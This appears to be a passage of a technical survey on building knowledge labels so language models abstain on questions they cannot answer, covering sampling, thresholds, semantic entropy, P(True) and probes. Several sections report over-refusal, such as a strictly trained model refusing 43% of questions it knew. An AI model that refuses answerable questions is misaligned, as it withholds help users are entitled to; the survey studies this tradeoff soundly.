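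Every question in this dataset concerns something in the pretraining data, so the refusals teach the model to decline questions about facts it was trained on but cannot recall. None of the refusals involve facts missing from that data, such as events after it ends. The model may learn to decline those questions too, but Meta does not report testing this. Meta also does not report how many responses it collected, what counted as "consistently", or how much the method reduced hallucinations.

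Microsoft used a related method for its 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the model almost never admitted ignorance without this training. Microsoft had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a correct answer and a refusal for each of a set of trivia questions, including some from TriviaQA. For supervised fine-tuning, the target was the correct answer if Phi-4 usually answered the question correctly and the refusal if it was usually wrong. GPT-4o also wrote an unanswerable variant of each question, and the target for these was always a refusal.

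Microsoft's preference data needed no cutoff. If Phi-4 sometimes got a question right, the data ranked the correct answer above a refusal, and if it sometimes got the question wrong, the data ranked a refusal above the wrong answer. A question with mixed results produced both pairs, which together ranked the correct answer first, the refusal second and the wrong answer last. The Phi-4 Technical Report warns that such training also removes some correct answers. For example, a model that always guesses and is right 6% of the time might, after training, be right 3% of the time, be wrong 3% of the time and refuse otherwise, because some of the original 6% were lucky guesses.

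Large laboratories appear to have published little about their knowledge labels since then, and the newer descriptions come mostly from research papers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, extended the idea from short answers to long ones, where a single response may contain some facts that the model knows and others that it does not. Their method, Recall Rewrite, labels each claim separately. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini splits a human-written response into claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The model that is to be trained answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. A claim counts as known if

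- at least two of the five questions receive a supporting answer, and
- no more than two receive a contradicting answer.

GPT-5 mini then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, 79.4% of the factual claims passed.

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on the rewritten responses and asked it for short biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after training on the original responses. The model also refused 252 of the 500 requests instead of four, and its supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The model became much more reliable but gave users only half as much correct information.

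### How many attempts are enough

A label based on a few responses can be wrong by chance, and it is easy to calculate how often. Let *p* be the model's true accuracy on a question, meaning the share of correct responses it would give over an unlimited number of attempts with the same prompt and settings. With *n* independent attempts, the probability that the question gets the label "known" is

- *p* for a single attempt,
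- 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ if one correct response is enough, and
- *p*ⁿ if all *n* responses must be correct.

| True accuracy | One attempt | At least one right in ten | Ten right in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | about 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | about 100% | 35% |

With one attempt, a question that the model gets wrong nine times in ten has a 10% chance of counting as known. Under Yang and colleagues' main rule, which counts a question as known if any of ten attempts is correct, that chance is 65%. The strict rule, which requires all ten to be correct, labels a question with 90% accuracy as unknown 65% of the time. Ten attempts therefore do not make a label more accurate if the developer only checks whether any or all of them are correct.

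More attempts would not help the lenient rule, which becomes more lenient as *n* grows. If a model is right 1% of the time, the chance of at least one correct response is about 10% in ten attempts and 80% in 160. This may be one reason why SliCK's WeaklyKnown category contains so many questions that the model later gets wrong. A fixed cutoff on the share of correct responses behaves better, because the measured share approaches the true accuracy as the number of attempts rises. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

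√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a question with a true accuracy of 0.5, this is 16 percentage points with ten attempts and 4 with 160. Ten attempts can thus separate questions that a model nearly always gets right from those it nearly always gets wrong, but they say little about whether its accuracy is 0.4 or 0.6. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) avoids most of these doubtful cases by leaving them out. It labels a question known if at least seven of ten responses are correct, and unknown if fewer than three are. (The paper has "incorrect" in the second rule, apparently by mistake.)

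These figures account only for random variation in sampling. If a prompt is confusing, sampling a thousand responses to it will precisely measure how the model handles that prompt, but not necessarily whether it knows the answer. SliCK partly addresses this problem by using ten sets of examples, so its 170 answers are more informative than 170 answers to one prompt would be.

The computation required grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Sampling ten responses to each question in TriviaQA's training set produces about 876,000 responses, and sampling 170 would produce nearly 15 million. Short answers from a small model take little compute, but a model that reasons before it answers may write hundreds of words on every attempt. *KARL* notes that developers must also repeat the work for each new model, since the labels do not transfer.

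A developer can avoid some of this sampling. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, they can stop at the first wrong response, because the label can no longer change. For a question with a true accuracy of 0.5, that takes two attempts on average. Under the lenient rule, they can stop at the first correct response. But stopping early gives up the sampled accuracy that made the CONFIDENCE targets better than the plain labels.

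A developer can also use the same number of responses to cover more questions. With 80,000 responses, a developer could test 8,000 questions ten times each or 80,000 questions once each. A label from a single attempt is unreliable, but such labels are correct on average. Among many questions with a true accuracy of 0.9, about 90% will be labelled known. A model trained on enough of these labels could learn to be about 90% sure of such questions, provided it can recognize them. MULTISAMPLE uses the same principle by treating every response as a separate label. One attempt at each of many questions may therefore be a reasonable choice for training. It is a poor choice for a test set, where a wrong label counts a good answer or a justified refusal as a failure.

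## Choosing the accuracy threshold between known and unknown

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in seven of ten attempts. Whether it should answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong answer in a quiz app loses the user a point, while a wrong answer about the maximum dose of a drug could kill someone. A developer could reasonably label a question with a sampled accuracy of 0.7 as known for the quiz app and unknown for a medical app. Developers therefore have to set the threshold by judging the harm errors would do, which they can't determine by measuring the model.

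### From a penalty to a threshold

A simple scoring rule turns this judgment into a number. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and an abstention scores 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one (*c* = 1), the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong answer loses nine points (*c* = 9), the threshold is 0.9. For a question with an accuracy of 0.7, the expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points under the first penalty and 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points under the second. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

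The calculation also works in reverse. To make answering worthwhile only above a target confidence *t*, the penalty has to be

*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that evaluations state both the target and this penalty in the prompt, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the target of 0.75, which is a slip.)

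The same formula gives the penalty for wrong answers that existing labeling rules imply. Yang and colleagues counted a question as known if at least one of ten responses was correct, which is a threshold of 0.1. That makes sense only if the penalty for a wrong answer is a ninth of the reward for a right one. Cheng and colleagues used a threshold of 1.0, which no finite penalty can justify, and they say they chose it for simplicity. The AA-Omniscience test subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so its implied threshold is 0.5. A model that had learned to abstain below 0.9 would score lower on that test than it could, because it would decline questions it gets right 70% of the time.

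*p* should describe the answer the user will get, but sampled accuracy depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a model answers a question ten times at temperature 1, giving the right answer six times and four different wrong answers. At temperature 0 it will probably give the right answer every time. A developer who measures accuracy at temperature 1 but plans to release the model at temperature 0 may be applying the rule to the wrong number.

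### What happens as the threshold rises

Cheng and colleagues used ten responses per question, which allowed ten possible thresholds, from 0.1 to 1.0. They built a dataset for each threshold and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on each dataset. As the threshold rose, more questions were labeled "unknown", up to 54.95% of the TriviaQA test questions at 1.0. The trained models also gave fewer correct answers and made more justified refusals, but the combined share of the two rose.

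At the strictest threshold, the fine-tuned model's responses were distributed as follows:

| Outcome | Share of test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 28.57% |
| Justified refusal | 46.19% |
| Refusal of a known question | 19.24% |
| Wrong answer | 6.00% |

The model gave almost five correct answers for each wrong one. It also refused 43% of the questions labelled known, all of which the original model had answered correctly ten times out of ten. So a strict threshold removed doubtful answers but also made the model decline many questions that, as far as the labels can show, were safe to answer.

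Cheng and colleagues conclude that a high threshold makes a model more truthful and a low one makes it more helpful. In their preference training, the best combined share of correct answers and justified refusals was 74.28% with a threshold of 0.5 and 77.89% with 1.0. Part of that difference is automatic, because a stricter threshold also counts refusals as justified on more test questions. The combined share also gives a justified refusal the same credit as a correct answer, whereas the payoff rule gives it none. A user who faces a small penalty for errors could easily prefer the lower-scoring model.

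### Requiring ten correct responses out of ten

The ten-out-of-ten rule rejects many questions that the model almost always gets right. One with a true accuracy of 95% ends up labelled unknown 40% of the time. The table compares this rule with a slightly looser one that requires nine correct responses:

| True accuracy | Labelled unknown if all ten must be right | Labelled unknown if nine must be right |
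|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 89% | 62% |
| 0.90 | 65% | 26% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.4% |

Whether these labels are errors depends on the intended penalty for a wrong answer, *c*. With *c* = 9, answering the question that the model gets right 95% of the time earns 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points on average, so "unknown" is the wrong label. The looser rule makes this mistake much less often. But it labels a question that the model gets right 80% of the time as known 38% of the time, and answering that question loses a point on average. Neither rule is right for every mix of questions, and a developer who has settled on a penalty would do better to collect more responses.

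The strict rule also becomes more demanding as the number of responses grows. With ten responses, a question has an even chance of passing if the model's true accuracy on it is about 93%, which corresponds to a penalty of about 14 points. With 100, that accuracy rises to 99.3% and the penalty to over 140. Two developers who both report a threshold of 1.0 may therefore have set very different standards if they sampled different numbers of responses.

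### Alternatives to a single cutoff

Some developers drop questions with mixed results. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, for example, drops those with three to six correct responses out of ten. A question with a true accuracy of 0.5 then has a 77% chance of being dropped, but still a 17% chance of being labelled known. Whether dropping these questions improves the trained model has to be tested by experiment. But they are also the questions whose labels depend on the threshold. Every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 gives the remaining questions the same labels, so the training data are identical for any penalty from about 0.4 to 2.3 points. The model gets no examples of questions with intermediate accuracy, so its behaviour on them depends on how it generalizes.

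Another option is to keep the sampled accuracy in the training target, as Yang and colleagues did with "I'm about 90% confident". Users can then apply their own thresholds. For example, someone facing a penalty of 9 could ignore every answer given with less than 90% confidence. However, this format discards the accuracy for questions below the cutoff for "known", because they all get the same apology. This loses no information under Yang and colleagues' lenient cutoff, since the model got all ten responses wrong on each of those questions. With a cutoff of 0.9, a question with eight correct responses out of ten would get the same apology as one with none.

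Models do not always learn graded confidence. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to state how likely its answer was to be right. In two of three training runs, the model stated 29% for about 99% of its answers. The method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different values.

Yang and colleagues' MULTISAMPLE method replaces each wrong response with an apology, which preserves the proportion of right and wrong responses without an explicit threshold. But it discards the wrong answers, so the training data no longer shows whether the model repeated one mistake or made several different ones. The method may also reintroduce a threshold. A model that learned these proportions perfectly, and then always answered or abstained according to which was more likely, would answer whenever its accuracy was above one half.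 That policy is right if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, but it makes the model answer too often if the penalty is 9.

### One model for several thresholds

Cheng and colleagues also tried putting the threshold into the instruction, in a method they call Idk-HIR (for "hindsight instruction relabeling"). They combined the datasets for all ten thresholds and added an eleventh in which every target is a refusal. Before each question, they stated the model's "knowledge expression confidence level", which is 1.1 minus the threshold. The strictest threshold, 1.0, becomes level 0.1, and the most lenient, 0.1, becomes level 1.0.

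A question with six correct responses out of ten then appears eleven times in the training data. Its target is a refusal at levels 0 to 0.4 and a correct answer at levels 0.5 to 1.0. Together, the eleven copies preserve the sampled accuracy to the nearest tenth, which a single label would not. Like the other methods, this one discards the content of the wrong answers.

At the strictest threshold, the combined model correctly answered or justifiably refused 75.91% of the TriviaQA test questions, compared with 74.75% for ordinary fine-tuning at that threshold. On Natural Questions, the figures were 72.30% and 69.92%. It also did better than the separately trained models at the other thresholds. A developer can therefore serve cautious and less cautious users with one model, apparently without losing quality.

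That result covers only thresholds that were in the training data. Moon tested new ones in a similar experiment, with training targets based on a recalibrated P(True) score instead of sampled accuracy. After OLMo 3 was trained to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds mostly corrected this, and the model answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But it lost most of its caution when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, answering 93% of questions at 0.75.

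### Thresholds set by the user or the subject

Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it could do. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general evaluation, because the harm varies with the question, the application and the people using it. Recently, researchers have mostly studied whether a model can follow a threshold stated in the prompt, which would let an application supply its own. Someone still has to choose a default, because users rarely specify a threshold, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

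The same study tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions in February 2026. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

Smaller models may hardly react to the threshold they are given. In 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Moon found that adding a line to the prompt that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one point, though the rate had little room to rise. Without the line, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points. Wording mattered for a larger model too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026)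 reports that Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80% when given a prompt written for GPT-4o. Of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to the accuracy threshold in its prompt, although early attempts failed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model's refusal rate still did not depend on the threshold after training with a random threshold in each prompt and a matching penalty for errors. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), He, He and colleagues attribute this failure largely to the training algorithm, which rescaled the rewards and usually erased the difference between a small penalty and a large one. They removed the rescaling and kept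 the largest penalties from dominating. As the stated target then rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested.

A confidence score that is accurate on one set of questions may be misleading on another, which makes it harder to set a threshold for each subject. Moon adjusted P(True) to match actual accuracy on TriviaQA and used it to filter answers to PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. With a threshold of 0.75, the filter accepted answers to 29% of the questions, and enough of those answers were wrong that abstaining on every question would have scored better.

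*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a separately trained model that decides which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. Compared with a filter based on P(True), this model raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On Natural Questions, without readjustment, it beat the filter but did worse than always abstaining.

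Labels based on sampled accuracy avoid this problem while the developer builds the dataset, because the developer counts the model's correct responses to each question. After training, the model has no such count for a new question and must judge its own chances of answering correctly. So even if every training label used a threshold of 0.9, a developer who wants 90% accuracy in medicine needs medical questions with reference answers to check that the model achieves it.

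## Labels from consistency and confidence, without reference answers

Developers often have questions but no trusted answers, for example when the questions come from users. They can still check whether a model's responses to the same question agree, or measure how confident the model is in them. Both approaches assume that a model answers consistently and confidently when it knows a fact, and inconsistently when it is guessing. That is true often enough to be useful, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

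### Measuring the spread of answers

Zhang and colleagues used this idea in a variant of their method called R-Tuning-U. They collected ten answers to each question at temperature 0.7 and calculated the entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are:

*u* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the share of the ten responses that give answer *j*. If nine responses are "Ouagadougou" and one is "Bamako", the entropy is

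−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

If three different answers appear four, three and three times, it is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09

Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give 2.30. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so nine "Bamako" and one "Ouagadougou" would also give 0.33.

The researchers then ranked the questions by entropy and labeled the more uncertain half "unsure" and the rest "sure". These labels required no reference answers, but every target still began with one, as in R-Tuning's main method.

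A fixed half is a strange choice because it ignores how much the model knows. If the model can answer 90% of the questions, at least 40% of the dataset will be known questions marked "unsure". If it can answer only 10%, at least 40% will be unknown questions marked "sure". And if the model gives ten identical answers to each of most of the questions, those questions all have zero entropy, so the ranking can't separate them.

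R-Tuning-U still did about as well as the version with reference answers. Its average precision was higher in all six comparisons on the short factual questions of ParaRel, by 0.1 to 3.6 points, but in only two of six on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, where it was lower by as much as 4.8 points. The half-and-half split may have suited ParaRel because the largest model had correctly answered close to half (42%) of the questions on the trained subjects before training.

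Zhang and colleagues also tried measuring consistency only at test time. They fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way, asked it each test question ten times, and used the share of the most common answer as its confidence. R-Tuning-U had a higher average precision in all twelve comparisons, and it doesn't need ten attempts at every user's question. (The test-time method can give only ten levels of confidence, which may have put it at a disadvantage.)

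### Grouping answers by meaning

R-Tuning-U treats two wordings of the same answer as different answers. If a model responds "Ouagadougou" four times, "It's Ouagadougou" three times and "The capital is Ouagadougou" three times, the entropy is 1.09, the same as if those responses had named three different cities. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping the responses by meaning, which puts all ten in one group and gives an entropy of zero.

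Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two responses in the same group if a second language model judged that each implied the other in the context of the question. They tested semantic entropy, the entropy over these groups, on 30 combinations of tasks and models, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023. Its average AUC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True).

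The program can group answers incorrectly. When the researchers asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate groups, so the model appeared uncertain about a date it had right. Answers can also vary because a question is ambiguous or has several correct answers.

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, turned the measure into knowledge labels for Llama 3 8B:

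1. They collected one response to each question at temperature 0.1 and ten more at temperature 1.
2. They calculated the semantic entropy of the ten.
3. If it was above a threshold, the training target was "I don't know the answer." Otherwise the target was the model's own low-temperature response.

This removes the reference answer from the targets as well as the labels. But the researchers chose the best of nine thresholds by grading the trained models on questions with reference answers, so a developer would still need some reference answers.

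They scored each model by its distance from a perfect one, where *I* is the number of wrong answers, *C* the number of correct answers and *D* the number of questions:

distance = √((*I*² + (*D* − *C*)²) / 2*D*²)

The table shows scores averaged over several datasets, where lower is better. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always abstains scores 0.71. A model that answers everything scores its error rate, so 0.38 means that 38% of its answers were wrong. The first two columns differ only in which model grouped the responses.

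| Test | Semantic entropy, grouped by Llama 3 70B | Semantic entropy, grouped by DeBERTa | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences, same dataset | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
| Full sentences, new dataset | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
| Short answers, new dataset | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

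With the better grouping model, semantic entropy beat both kinds of R-Tuning in every row. R-Tuning-U did badly on full sentences, as expected of a method that counts wordings. The reduction in hallucination of up to 30.1% that Tjandra and colleagues report is the improvement in distance over R-Tuning-U on full sentences. Compared with no fine-tuning, the improvement in that row is 4%. For full sentences, the method also depends on a grouping model much larger than the model being trained, because with DeBERTa, a small older model, the result was worse than no fine-tuning.

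The score is also lenient toward guessing. Under this formula, the penalty for a wrong answer is never larger than the reward for a right one, so the score is of little use for applications where errors have serious consequences.

### Confidence from the model itself

The probability the model gave to the words of its own answer is the measure of confidence that takes the least compute, since it needs only one attempt. But this probability is low when there are many ways to phrase the same answer, and further training can distort it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that a model trained with human feedback was badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities did not match how often it was right. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of test questions.

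A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues considered training a model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" in steps of ten percentage points, but dropped the idea after seeing no major gains in early experiments. Moon's mixed results suggest that this ability is still hard to train reliably.

P(True), in which a model judges its own answers, was more successful. With a model of 52 billion parameters, answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before it judged one of them helped further on short-answer tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, however, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. Twenty examples improved them, but each needs a correct verdict, so the method again requires a few reference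 answers.

P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, from the question alone, of how likely it is to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model and trained it to make this estimate. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". This trained the output to give a probability instead of a yes or no.

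Training P(IK) requires reference answers, but once trained, it can label questions that have none. A developer could grade the model on 10,000 trivia questions, train P(IK) on the grades, and apply it to 100,000 more. This works best if the new questions resemble the old ones. After training on TriviaQA, P(IK) had an AUC of 0.864 on other TriviaQA questions, but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on a story-completion test. Training on the story task as well raised the AUC on that task to 0.853.

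Some evidence suggests that P(True) is worse than repeated sampling at finding unknown questions. Gekhman and colleagues made a preliminary comparison between P(True) and SliCK, which uses repeated sampling. When both methods marked a similar share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the questions P(True) had marked, so more of P(True)'s labels were wrong.

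However, the researchers applied P(True) to the reference answer. A developer without reference answers would have to apply it to the model's own answer, which the researchers did not test.

### Long answers and ordinary text

Long responses again need a label for each claim. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, introduced a method called UNIT that scores each claim in a human-written response. It uses the probabilities the model gives to alternative words at each position:

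certainty of a word = (probability of alternatives with the same meaning) / (probability of alternatives that agree or contradict)

When a model writes that Paris has 2 million people, it might give 60% probability to "2" or "two" and 20% to numbers that contradict the claim. The certainty of "2" is then 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The calculation leaves out alternatives that only change the subject. The uncertainty of the claim is one minus the product of these certainties for all its words.

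Wu and colleagues marked the most uncertain quarter of all claims, which has the same weakness as R-Tuning-U's fixed half. They tried two kinds of training target. In the first, a language model rewrote the response without the uncertain claims. In the second, they left the response unchanged and added a "reflection" at the end that listed the uncertain claims, or gave a general warning if there were more than ten.

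Removing the claims made Llama 3.1 8B's biographies much more truthful but less informative. After training on the shortened answers, 71% of the claims in them were true, compared with 50% after training on a full set of long human-written answers. Qwen2.5 14B's truthfulness rose by only five points.

The reflections worked less well. In the same setting, Llama partly learned to report its uncertainty. Its reflections separated uncertain claims from certain ones with a balanced accuracy of 69%, where guessing gives 50%. But its uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. The reflections separated false claims from true ones with a balanced accuracy of only 54%, and even the best possible cutoff on the uncertainty scores would have reached just 64%.

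Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, worked with ordinary text instead of questions. They added a token meaning "I don't know" to a model's vocabulary and continued its pretraining. Whenever the model's most probable next token was wrong, they moved part of the training target from the right token to the new one:

share moved = ½ × (1 − probability of the right token / probability of the top token)

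Suppose the text is "The capital of Burkina Faso is". If the model gives "Bamako" a probability of 80% and "Ouagadougou" 10%, 44% of the target moves to the new token. If it gives them 30% and 25%, only 8% moves. This share is called the uncertainty factor, although it is much larger when the model is confidently wrong than when the two probabilities are close. The method needs no labelled questions because the next word of the text serves as the reference answer.

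On TriviaQA questions rewritten as sentences to complete, the share of Mistral 7B's answers that were right rose from 52.0% to 72.5%, with no loss of right answers. On PopQA, that share rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the share of all questions the model answered correctly fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. The method failed on very small models, which lost most of their right answers.

### Searching for the boundary

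These methods all label existing text. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) instead trained a system to find questions on either side of a model's knowledge boundary. A 9-billion-parameter model writes a question, a smaller model answers it, and the system receives a reward for a large change in entropy from one answer to the next. Wang and Lu counted questions with an entropy of 40 or less as within the boundary and those with 170 or more as beyond it. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 responses fell in between.

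That clean division probably reflects the type of question more than what the model knows. The questions "beyond" the boundary include "Are there limits to human creativity?", with an entropy of 211, and one about the challenges telemedicine might face. A model can answer these in many reasonable ways, and knowing more facts wouldn't settle them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the entropy of a single token choice is at most about 17 bits, so scores near 200 are presumably sums over many tokens, which would make long answers look uncertain. A low score doesn't guarantee that the model knows the answer, either. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" scored 27, even though there were several such wars. Training a model to refuse the high-entropy questions would mostly teach it to avoid open-ended discussion.

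### When a model is consistently wrong

If a model answers "Bamako" ten times out of ten, the entropy of its answers is zero, and every method based on agreement will label the question as known, whether or not the answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not detect consistent errors, which a model may have learned from mistakes in its training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem. They counted an error as consistent if 15 responses at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature 0. An answer that the model gives 95% of the time would pass this test a little less than half the time, so the standard is strict. They then tested how well three measures could tell each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUCs across four models and two datasets:

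| Measure | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy fails almost automatically here, since the researchers selected errors that showed no variation. The results for the other two measures are more informative. P(True) loses much of its accuracy but usually stays above chance, so models retain some sign that these answers are wrong.

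A model may also make a consistent error even when it has the fact. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when other tests show that they have the right knowledge. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies hallucinations by knowledge and certainty separately. If a model has the fact, a better prompt might help more than training it to refuse.

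The damage from a consistent error depends on the training target. Tjandra and colleagues train the model on its own response, which reinforces "Bamako". R-Tuning-U trains it on "Ouagadougou" followed by "I am sure", which teaches the model to claim certainty about a fact it got wrong.

A developer with reference answers can find these questions and has two better options. One is to drop them, as CRaFT, another refusal-training method, does with a certainty filter. The model is then trained to refuse mainly on questions where its answers vary. It can plausibly learn to recognize that pattern, and it is less likely to start refusing questions it answers confidently and correctly. But it gets no training against its confident errors.

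The other option is to train the model to refuse questions it consistently gets wrong. Meta's procedure for Llama 3 does this by writing refusals for them, and Cohen and colleagues' formula also puts most weight on such errors. This targets the mistakes most likely to mislead a user. However, the model has to learn to refuse when it appears sure, and the weak results for P(True) suggest that it will often struggle to tell these cases from correct answers, so it will probably refuse too often. Dropping these questions seems safer when the main worry is losing correct answers. Refusing them makes more sense when errors would do serious harm, provided the developer checks how many correct answers are lost.

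It is unclear how often this matters for current models. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. If that trend has continued, consistent errors make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, and labels based on agreement get worse at finding mistakes as models improve. The hallucination rates of late 2026 do not settle the question, because they count wrong answers without measuring whether a model would repeat them.

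Comparing two models could expose some of these errors, although a disagreement does not show which model is wrong. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong.

A developer can also estimate how often consistent answers are wrong by having an expert check a random sample of them. If 20 of 200 are wrong, about 10% of the "known" labels on consistently answered questions are false, with a standard error of about two percentage points. This takes far less work than writing reference answers for the whole dataset, but it does not identify the false labels outside the sample.

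## Labels from probes of the model's internal states

A developer can also take labels from a probe of the model's activations, the tool that Gekhman and colleagues used to look for hidden knowledge. Labelling uses the probe for an easier task, predicting whether the model's own answer will be correct. The developer grades the model's answers to some questions, trains the probe on those grades and uses it to label the remaining questions.

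### How a linear probe works

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for that token, called activations (4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B). The developer chooses one layer and one token and records that list as *x*. Developers usually choose the last token because its activations can depend on all the tokens before it.

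If the text ends with the question, the probe predicts whether the model is about to answer correctly, much as P(IK) does, but if the text also includes the model's answer, it predicts whether that answer is correct, as P(True) does. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) gives a reason to expect the two to produce different results. The signs that a model's answer is true depend mainly on information passing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant fact, and come mainly from the answer itself when it doesn't.

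The most common linear probe is a logistic regression:

probability that the answer is correct = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* · *x* means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the grades as well as possible. Where *w* · *x* + *b* = 0, the probability is exactly one half. With two activations, the points where this happens form a line. With three they form a plane, and people use the same word for the equivalent in 4,096 dimensions. The signed distance of a question from the plane is

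*d*(*x*) = (*w* · *x* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The distance is positive on the side where the probe predicts a correct answer. Suppose there are only two activations, with *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = −10, so that ‖*w*‖ = 5:

| Activations | *w* · *x* + *b* | Signed distance | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
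| (2, 2) | 4 | 0.8 | 98% |
| (1, 1.5) | −1 | −0.2 | 27% |
| (0, 1) | −6 | −1.2 | 0.2% |

For a given probe, the distance and the probability can each be calculated from the other. Labelling questions by their side of the plane therefore means using a probability threshold of 0.5, which suits a penalty of one point for a wrong answer. For a penalty of nine points, the developer would require *w* · *x* + *b* to be above ln 9, or about 2.2, assuming that the probe's probabilities are accurate.

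*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler way to find a direction. It averaged the activations for questions a model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference as *w*. With the activations already collected, this took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. About 160 graded questions were enough for a useful probe, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540.

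### GeoDe

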